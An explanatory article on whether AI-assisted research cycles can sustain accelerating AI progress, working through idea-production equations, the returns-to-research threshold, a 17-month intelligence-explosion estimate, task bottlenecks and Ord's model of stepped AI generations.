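# Can faster research cycles sustain rapid AI progress, or do returns to research diminish?

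## What a research cycle is and what is in dispute

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is largely experimental. Researchers can only partly predict from theory which changes will improve a large AI model, so they propose a change, build it, test it and then decide what to try next. These steps make up a research cycle. Until a few years ago, people carried out all of them. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of the testing, so a researcher could get from an idea to a first result much sooner.

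Better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. But economists have long observed that in most fields each advance takes more work than the one before. Whether AI progress can keep accelerating depends on which effect is larger, and researchers disagree about that.

### One trip round the cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would reason better if its training text contained more computer code. The idea may come in a moment or take years of experience. The researcher then needs a program that assembles the new mix of text and trains a test model on it. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software from an instruction, now do much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

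The first experiment is small. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mix of training data, reports how long such experiments take. Training a model with 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) took 0.2 hours on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Training one with 100 million took 1.7 hours. A single test provides little evidence, and the project trained more than a thousand models at each size, but a lab with enough chips can run them side by side and see results the same day.

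Someone then has to judge whether the gain is real or luck, and whether it will hold in a model hundreds of times larger. Small tests can mislead about whether it will hold, so promising ideas go on to a bigger test. In *LinMix*, a one-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. A four-billion-parameter model took about two days on 32 GPUs and used roughly a thousand times the computing of the 100-million-parameter test. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026), a study of how to proportion a model's internal layers, reports about three days for a three-billion-parameter model and eight days for an eight-billion one, on eight GPUs.

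Ideas that pass go into a full training run, which takes months. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an openly published model with 32 billion parameters. Training and evaluating it took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and cost about $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, and nine on post-training, which adapts it to the tasks people will give it. The developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings because they could not work out the best ones from theory. At the largest companies, a training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

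A company combines the ideas that survived testing into one run of that length, so each long cycle contains many short ones. After training, the company tests the model for safety and releases it, though its own researchers often use the model before the public does. A software improvement can therefore return to research almost at once, whereas a better chip has to wait years for factories and construction. The generation time is the time from one improved AI system to the next one it helps to build.

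AI helps with some parts of this path more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding what to test, interpreting results, choosing the next idea). Anthropic says its Claude models match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lag well behind them at choosing goals. OpenAI reports a similar division, in which people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Both companies sell the products they describe, which makes their claims of strength less credible than their admissions of weakness.

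So AI has mainly shortened the steps that were already short, and has done much less to reduce the weeks that chips take to finish a training run. Faster steps also turn slower ones into bottlenecks, as Anthropic found with human code review once agents wrote more code.

### Level, growth and effort

The output of AI research is usually measured as algorithmic efficiency (A), which is how little computing a given AI capability needs; if A doubles, half the computing suffices. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is a change in level. The growth rate is the proportional change per year, which here means multiplying by about two and a half on average. A level can keep rising while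 its growth rate falls, and people who call progress "slowing" do not always say which they mean.

The measure is incomplete because, as Chan and colleagues point out, some advances let models do an old task with fewer resources while others let a new model do what earlier models could not, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two kinds against each other.

Research effort (E) is the quantity of research input per unit of time. Some studies count people, others count money or computing, and the choice changes the answer. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, the computing that runs AI agents, and experiment compute, which is computing used to test ideas rather than to train the released model. They cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used about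 10 per cent.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If 100 researchers raise A by half in a year, and it later takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters even though progress has not slowed. When researchers use AI, measured productivity depends on what a study counts as effort. A good coding agent shows up as higher productivity if the study counts only people's work, but as more effort if it also counts the agent's.

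An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent and everything else stays put. Two of them matter most here:

- Lambda (λ) is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery from one per cent more research effort at the same moment. With λ at 0.5, doubling the staff raises the rate of discovery by only about 41 per cent, perhaps because some of the newcomers repeat one another's work.
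- Beta (β) is how fast further proportional gains get harder as the technology improves. With β at 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort buys.

Both come from the equation that economists use for the production of ideas. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research effort (r).

### Three claims about faster research

People who say that AI will speed up AI research may mean any of three things, which an imaginary lab helps to distinguish. The lab's efficiency index starts at 100. Each year's research adds points in direct proportion to effort (in the terms above, λ and β both equal 1), and the first year's research adds 100 points.

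| The lab's research effort | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 33% |
| Doubles once, at the start | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 40% |
| Doubles every year through hiring and new chips | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 100% |
| Comes from the lab's own AI, in proportion to the index | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 100% |
| Comes from the lab's own AI, and rises faster than the index | 100 | 200 | 483 | 1,544 | 220% |

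The most modest claim is that research gets faster once. Suppose a new tool doubles what everyone at a lab can do. Growth in the first year is 200 per cent instead of 100, but by the third year it is 40 per cent instead of 33. The lab stays at a higher level, but nearly all of the extra growth has gone.

A stronger claim is that progress stays faster for as long as inputs keep growing. The lab that doubles its effort every year grows at a steady 100 per cent. If it stops expanding after the third year, growth drops to 50 per cent in the fourth and 33 per cent in the fifth. Real AI companies have been expanding in a roughly similar way. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. AI tools could speed up progress further by making effective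 effort grow faster, but under this claim continued growth still depends on inputs from outside the research cycle.

The third claim is that acceleration can sustain itself, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. A feedback loop is not enough for this. In the fourth row, the lab's own AI supplies all the additional effort, but growth only holds steady. Growth rises only in the last row, where a one per cent higher index brings 1.5 per cent more effort. Cunningham and colleagues give the general condition that, with outside inputs fixed, a one per cent higher level of A must raise the amount of new improvement by more than one per cent. At exactly one per cent growth is steady, and below that it fades. Chan and colleagues express the same threshold through r. If AI does all the research and effective effort rises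 in proportion to A, progress fades when r is below 1, holds its pace at 1 and accelerates above 1. Both groups judge that the feedback has not yet reached the threshold, and neither group rules out that it soon will.

The third and fourth rows of the table are identical for three years, although one lab depends on outsiders and the other does not. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. A steep capabilities curve is therefore weak evidence for the third claim. Better evidence would be what happens to the curve when hiring and chip purchases stop, but no large AI company has run that experiment.

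These differences are easy to miss because people use the same terms to mean different things. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a note on the phrase "recursive self-improvement" by two of the economists behind the Cunningham paper. Some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for research with no human involvement at all. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances compressed into months or less.

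### Good's argument

The case for acceleration goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. The famous version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

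If such a machine exists, the argument is sound up to the point where it designs a better one. The explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too fast. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor designs one 5 per cent better than itself, and the gains keep halving, then every machine designs a better one but none is more than 22 per cent better than the first. If each gain is 10 per cent instead, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times better than the first. Even that is only steady growth per generation, and an explosion requires the gains to get larger or the generations to get shorter.

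Good's argument thus assumes that improvements in the designer at least offset the rising difficulty of design or, in the terms above, that diminishing returns are weak. Cunningham and colleagues quote his passage and object that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some necessary input limits the loop. Writers sympathetic to Good had already noticed this assumption. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as an open question and proposed that each side write down its return curve, so that historical observations could count against it.

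### Whether trials compound or ideas run out

Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and their pace depends on how quickly they can run experiments and how many they can run at once. Those who expect acceleration reason that more experiments in the same time produce more improvements, and that these improvements make AI better at doing the research itself. This differs from biology, where a faster microscope helps the biologist make discoveries that don't in turn improve the microscope.

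Past technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, ran better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. They calculate that if the work were fully automated, efficiency gains at the present pace would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

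If people only steer research, the number of projects each person can steer has to keep rising for the gains to compound. Anthropic expects people who only steer to cover far more ground, even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, and calls the result compounding acceleration. But a researcher who goes from one project to ten has had a single large speed-up, which is the first claim.

The opposing view is that researchers take the easy ideas first. If a method contains a hundred easy improvements and agents find them in a month instead of a year, the company is eleven months ahead and then faces the same hard problems. Some improvements are also limited in size. Cunningham and colleagues cite the low-level code that runs a model on its chips: if it is 50 per cent efficient today, its efficiency can at most double. They suspect that filtering bad text out of the training data also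 gives only a one-time boost. Hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, and on this view there is no obvious reason AI should be different.

The reply is that the stock of ideas need not be fixed, since a better model can make methods worthwhile that made no sense with a worse one. Cunningham and colleagues note that past achievements can make further improvements easier as well as harder, and that developers are only beginning to learn how to build the practice tasks used to train newer models. How much this offsets the loss of easy ideas is an empirical question.

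People on different sides of this dispute agree that returns to research diminish. Someone can believe that easy ideas are found first and still fully accept the first two claims. Chan and colleagues take the third claim seriously, but the first opposing force they list is that easy ideas run out. They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation and physics set limits. How much AI could improve before then is uncertain.

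## Models of how research effort turns into ideas

Long before AI could do any research, economists trying to explain economic growth wrote equations for how research effort improves technology. The dispute over AI progress is about the same relationship. Most calculations of whether AI progress could accelerate by itself take one of these equations and replace the human researchers with AI.

### Romer's model and Jones's correction

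In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer treated ideas as the product of people whom firms pay to look for them, and who build on the ideas they already have. In its simplest form, his equation for the growth of technology is

dA/dt = θ · A · E

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, E is research effort (Romer counted skilled people), and θ is a constant for how productive those people are. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of θ · E, which depends only on effort because θ is constant. If a hundred researchers improve a technology by 2 per cent this year, the same number will still improve it by 2 per cent a year a century from now. By then the technology will be about seven times better, so a 2 per cent improvement will be a step about seven times larger.

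On this model, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate for good. That property also got the model into trouble. The number of researchers in rich countries rose many times over during the twentieth century, so growth should have become many times faster, and it did not. Charles Jones responded in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) by letting the two exponents that Romer had in effect set to 1 take other values:

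dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Romer's equation is the special case with β at 0 and λ at 1. Dividing by A again gives the form in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which applies Jones's model to AI:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time make one another less productive, for instance because two teams run the same experiment or because some steps of a problem must be done in order. A value above 1 would mean that researchers make one another more productive as their number grows.

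The exponent β measures how fast further gains get harder. When β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount every year, and when it is above 1, that amount shrinks. If a lab took on a rival's whole staff, λ would limit the added output immediately, but β would slow progress only as the lab's technology advanced.

Jones's equation also gives a way to estimate the returns to research from history. Growth stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort therefore equals λ/β, which is r. If a technology improves by 4 per cent a year while the effort behind it rises by 2 per cent a year, r is about 2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a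 report from the research organisation Forethought, and conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. But a record of steady growth is only enough to estimate the ratio. Many pairs of λ and β fit the record equally well, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

### A tenfold speed-up that happens once

In this example, a technology has a β of 1 and a constant research staff. Over ten years, the staff has raised the technology from almost nothing to a level of 100. It adds 10 points a year, so growth is now 10 per cent a year. Then a new tool makes all of the research ten times faster, including the thinking and experiments as well as the coding, and the staff adds 100 points a year. The growth rates in the table are annual rates at that moment.

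| Years after the speed-up | Level without it | Growth without it | Level with it | Growth with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 110 | 9.1% | 200 | 50% |
| 4 | 140 | 7.1% | 500 | 20% |
| 9 | 190 | 5.3% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 19 | 290 | 3.4% | 2,000 | 5% |

When the staff starts working ten times as fast, growth jumps to 100 per cent a year, halves within a year and returns to 10 per cent after nine years. By then the staff has done work that would have taken ninety years at the old pace, so it faces the problems it would otherwise have met in its hundredth year. Those problems would have allowed growth of 1 per cent a year at the old pace, so growth at ten times that pace is 10 per cent a year.

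The level of technology stays permanently higher than it would have been without the tool. After nine years it is more than five times as high, and the ratio slowly approaches ten. Growth also stays faster than it would have been, but both growth rates fall towards zero and the gap between them closes. How long the boost lasts depends on β. With β at 0.5, growth would take 18 years to return to 10 per cent, and the technology would improve a hundredfold over that time. With β at 0, which is Romer's case, growth would stay at 100 per cent.

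Making researchers work ten times as fast raises the rate of discovery more than hiring ten times as many, unless λ is at least 1. The speed-up multiplies the rate by ten whatever λ is, because the same people do the same work in the same order in a tenth of the time. Ten times the staff multiplies it by 10^λ, which is about 3.2 if λ is 0.5. The new people all start on the same day with the same knowledge, so several will try the same idea, and none can use a result that a colleague will only have next month. A single team working ten times as fast can use the result of its first experiment to choose the second.

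This advantage depends on every step getting faster. If a tool speeds up coding tenfold but experiments take as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by much less. The difference between speed and numbers also applies to AI researchers. A company that makes its AI systems cheaper to run can use the savings to run more copies, which may duplicate one another's work much as people do, or to run each copy faster, up to a point.

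### When AI supplies the effort

In the example, effort stayed constant after a single jump. Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, and that the amount of research it does rises in proportion to A. Then E = k · A, where k is a constant that reflects the number of chips. Putting k · A in place of E in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = θ · k^λ · A^(1−β+λ)

and dividing by A gives

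growth rate of A = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better technology now raises growth through λ, because better AI amounts to more research effort, and lowers it through β, because the remaining gains are harder to find. The first effect is larger when λ − β is positive, which for positive β is equivalent to r being above 1.

When r is below 1, A keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, for example, A rises with the square of time in the long run, so it quadruples whenever the elapsed time doubles. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, and each doubling of A takes as long as the one before.

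When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. If the first takes eight months, the next four, then two, then one, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 16 months. This is hyperbolic growth, and economists call the date when the formula reaches infinity a singularity. Epoch AI calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing case "fizzle", labels it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

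Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition as a requirement that a 1 per cent higher A raise the amount of new improvement by more than 1 per cent. In Jones's equation, with a fixed number of human researchers, a 1 per cent higher A changes that amount by 1 − β per cent. This exceeds 1 per cent only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next proportional gain easier. Once AI does the research, the change is 1 − β + λ per cent, which exceeds 1 per cent exactly when λ is larger than β.

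None of this determines how fast progress would be when AI first becomes able to do all of AI research, which Eth and Davidson treat as a separate question. They argue that a company could soon afterwards run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump at once. They then ask whether it would keep accelerating.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated research workforce. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, a figure that Chan and colleagues say could be ten times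 too high or too low. The estimate rests on the assumption that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

A jump of this kind can matter more than the value of r. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is below the threshold, and that full automation makes progress ten times faster on the first day. The pace then declines, but if A doubles every four and a half months today, the pace would take about 27 months to fall back to today's level, and A would improve 100,000-fold in that time. Without the jump, A would improve about 64-fold in 27 months at a steady pace. This is the same one-off speed-up as before, but feedback makes it fade more slowly. Dramatic progress is therefore possible even when r is below 1, provided that the technology has that much room to improve.

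### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues use the closed loop to estimate how quickly AI progress could speed up. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

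For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of given ability. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, which is about 8.5. They round up to nine doublings and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

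By then the ninth doubling has taken about two weeks, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five.

The arithmetic is right, but adding up all the remaining doublings makes A infinite at about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints rule this out, since people or machines have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. So the formula must fail at some point, and the 17-month figure is useful only if it fails in the short period of about two months after the tenfold mark.

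The result is also sensitive to the inputs. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The table repeats the calculation with other values, always starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until the pace is ten times today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.01 | 1.90 | 53% | 9 months |
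| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 87% | 31 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 32 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | never |
| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 115% | never (the pace falls) |

The two rows with r at 1.39 differ only in that one has half the λ and half the β of the other. The ratio of λ to β, which is r, determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between them determines how fast, and that difference is hard to estimate from steady historical growth. Someone who accepts this value of r could therefore reasonably double the estimate of 17 months.

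The time to reach the tenfold mark is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Eth and Davidson settled on about six months, which would lengthen the estimate from 17 months to 23. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain since 2019 for matching GPT-2, which works out to a doubling about every nine months and would lengthen the estimate to 34 months. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, which assumes that full automation itself brings no jump. Any such jump would bring the tenfold mark closer.

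### What the calculation takes for granted

The value of 1.40 for λ is strange. It implies that ten times as many researchers would make discoveries 25 times as fast, so adding them would speed up discovery more than making every existing researcher ten times faster. Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as a reason to expect the opposite. λ also cannot stay constant over very large changes in effort. Going from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million automated ones, a 10,000-fold increase, would raise the rate of discovery about 400,000-fold if λ were 1.40 and a hundredfold if it were 0.5.

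Nobody has observed research at anything like that scale. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked these models against growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion would bring. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the conventional model, in which historical growth rates are enough to tell whether the loop explodes. They are not enough if adding parallel work stops helping, because λ would then be lower in the future than in the past.

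Chan and colleagues consider two ways that better software could increase research effort. If A measures how efficiently a finished model runs, doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, and E = k · A follows directly. If A measures how efficiently a company can train a model of given ability, a higher A produces more capable researchers rather than more of them, so the model needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable". The available estimates of r for AI research, including those behind the 17 months, measure training efficiency.

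Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency raises effective research effort by s per cent. The exponent in the growth equation becomes sλ − β, which with these values is positive only if s is above 0.72. If s is 0.8, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 55 months instead of 17, and if s is 0.7, progress never reaches it. But s could also be larger than 1. Chan and colleagues point out that a crowd of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case a more capable system raises effective research effort by a larger percentage than its efficiency gain. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be an extreme example of such a system.

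Whether research is fully automated also affects s. If a fixed number of people still do part of the work, better AI increases only the rest of the effort, so s is lower. This is the favourable case, because it assumes more AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. If research always requires a human step that cannot be sped up, no constant value of s describes the problem. Cunningham and colleagues add that the link between efficient algorithms and capable AI could also weaken. If capabilities had a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while capabilities did not.

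The calculation also holds only if r stays constant while A improves about 360-fold. If r is instead 1.39 for five doublings and then drops to 1, those doublings take 14 months and progress then stays at 3.9 times today's pace. If r drops below 1, progress starts to slow. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming constant values, and they describe acceleration at one point in time as compatible with a growth spurt that later ends. They think even a spurt would be notable, and progress at about four times today's pace would be.

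The starting value of r may be lower than the historical estimates. The calculation holds the stock of chips constant, but the estimates come from years when AI companies were buying chips very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have needed the extra chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias estimates of r upward. Epoch AI makes a similar point about software in general, which has improved about as rapidly as hardware, perhaps because better hardware lets people try more complex ideas. Chan and colleagues also say that r could be higher, because most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools around the model.

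Finally, the equation leaves out experiments, data and delays. Epoch AI warns that if experiments need computing power that better software does little to reduce, a model in which thinking alone produces progress overstates the case for a software singularity. In the equation, every improvement also feeds back into research immediately, whereas real AI systems arrive in generations. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how the time between rounds of research could change the outcome.

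So the 17-month figure is best read as a conditional estimate. Progress could become ten times faster in a year or two if AI took over all of AI research, the averages for three subfields held for the whole field at a fixed number of chips, and nothing else got in the way. The figure is much weaker as a forecast, because several of these conditions would shift the estimate in the same direction if they failed.

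### Ceilings, chips and money

Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) deals with one of these conditions, the room that software has left to improve. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with the uncertain inputs drawn from ranges, and so produces a spread of possible explosions instead of a single date. One of the inputs is how far software can improve before it reaches its effective limits. These limits cap the size of an explosion even when r starts well above 1, and the 17-month calculation leaves them out.

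Adding a ceiling makes the model more realistic, because AI can't improve without limit, but nobody knows where the limits are. To set the range, the researchers started from the efficiency of the human brain, asked various people how AI might improve beyond it and by how much, and had others review the answers. In an online discussion of the work, one of the researchers called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed it was fair to criticize the simulation for allowing far too little uncertainty, and to say that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range would presumably also put more on small ones.

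The analysis so far has held chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows them to change. It models research as a network of sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

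A two-sector version shows why this makes acceleration easier. Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that research effort rises in proportion to the quality of each. As before, steady growth requires each sector to improve at its own value of r times the growth rate of effort. But effort now grows at the sum of the two sectors' rates of improvement. Growth is therefore steady if the two values of r add up to exactly 1, and accelerates if they add up to more. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, growth would slow down in either sector alone, but it accelerates when the two are combined because the values add up to 1.2.

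Revenue can have a similar effect. If r for software is 0.8, progress holds its pace only if a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research effort by 1.25 per cent. Better software provides 1 per cent directly. The other 0.25 per cent could come from customers who pay more for better AI, if the company spends the revenue on more chips for research. Because this requires a growing stock of hardware, the acceleration is not self-sustaining in the narrow sense, which requires software improvements alone to be enough. Its pace is also limited by how fast factories, power supply and customers' budgets can grow.

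Davidson and colleagues illustrate their condition with a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This does not confirm or contradict the 17 months, because the six years run to the date at which the mathematics gives infinity, and the simulation has different sectors and feedback. The result suggests that very little automation outside software may be needed once software research is fully automated, which AI companies have not yet achieved.

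Davidson and colleagues find that hard-to-automate tasks do not overturn the result, as long as the automation of other tasks advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues interpret this as showing what could happen in principle. They add that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

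## Models in which some steps of research stay slow

A research cycle has several steps, and AI has shortened some of them much more than others. The equations in the last section don't include this difference. They use a single speedup for all of research.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days: four of coding, five of running experiments, and one of judging the result and choosing what to try next. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 0.4 days and the whole cycle takes 6.4, so the cycle is 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the cycle would still take six days, so faster coding alone can't make it more than 1.67 times as fast.

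After the tenfold gain, coding takes up 6 per cent of the cycle and experiments take up 78 per cent. Making coding ten times faster again would save less than nine hours, while halving the length of the experiments would save two and a half days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much of the total time that part takes.

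### When a lab can move its budget

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this reasoning from time to money. (He is not the Charles Jones whose equation the last section used.) He splits research into many tasks and models how much progress a fixed budget buys when machines get better at some tasks or take over more of them. That amount depends on a bottleneck parameter, which sets how far a very good result on one task can make up for poor results on others.

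Suppose two equally important tasks both run at a speed of 1, and AI then makes one of them a million times faster. If the parameter is 1, the overall speed is the ordinary average, about 500,000. If it is −1, as in Amdahl's law, the overall speed is the harmonic mean, which cannot exceed 2 however fast the accelerated task becomes.

In US and OECD statistics, about a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. Benjamin Jones starts from that share, assumes in his examples that machines already do half of all research tasks, and sets the parameter at −1. The table shows how much faster progress could initially become under these assumptions, on the same budget.

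| What AI achieves | Progress speeds up by at most |
|---|---|
| Infinite productivity at half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Infinite productivity at all of the tasks that machines already do | 2.25 times |
| All human tasks too, but only at machines' present productivity | 2.25 times |
| Infinite productivity, and a quarter of human tasks too | 4 times |
| Infinite productivity, and 90 per cent of human tasks too | 225 times |

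The first row accounts for the large share of research equipment, such as telescopes and buildings, that AI cannot replace. In the second row, Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5, since removing a third of the work leaves two thirds. The model gives 2.25 because the lab also moves the freed third of its budget to the remaining tasks, which multiplies progress by 1.5 again.

By the same reasoning, instant coding would speed up research in the ten-day example by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.67, if coding also took 40 per cent of the budget. But this assumes that money can replace time. A lab can spend a programmer's former salary on more experiments, but each one may still take five days.

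The table also shows that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. With these values, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of human research tasks. At 60 per cent, that speed-up requires machine productivity to rise roughly a hundredfold, and at 80 per cent, roughly tenfold.

How much weight these numbers deserve depends on the parameter. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. That study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve. Jones also points out that computers run regressions in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that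 rate. This suggests strong bottlenecks in economics, but AI research could be different. He expects very large gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest ones where experiments are a large share, as in drug development. AI research has features of both, because its product is software but testing that software takes a lot of computing.

These figures are for the initial jump. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) follows the feedback loop further and finds that if humans still have to do some essential tasks, growth slows as people become the limiting factor. But the share of tasks that humans do may keep shrinking. In Benjamin Jones's model, if machines are infinitely productive, halving that share makes progress four times as fast. A lab that could halve it every year would therefore keep accelerating.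 This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding, from the last section, that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks.

### Improvement that comes in steps

Benjamin Jones's model gives the size of a speed-up but does not follow the feedback loop over time. Toby Ord of Oxford University models the loop over time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and concludes that the usual equations make a singularity look easier to reach than it is.

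Those equations are continuous, so every small gain speeds up research immediately, whereas real AI systems arrive one generation at a time. Ord compares this feedback to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous model is good enough for the microphone because the steps are short, but in AI they may last months or years.

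Suppose each generation of AI takes six months and adds the square of the current level to that level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over two and a half years. This eventually grows faster than any exponential, because an exponential multiplies by the same factor at each step, while here the factor rises without limit. If the same rule applied continuously, the level would become infinite after six months, when the stepped version has only doubled.

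The stepped version never becomes infinite, and a more generous rule would not change that. By any given date the lab has completed a finite number of generations, and each has added a finite amount. For A to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many generations have to fit in before it, so they must get shorter. Ord's Singularity Theorem states exactly what this takes. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive generations, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the improvements they bring. Then A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

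- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If both hold, all the generations finish by some date, and A passes every finite level before then.

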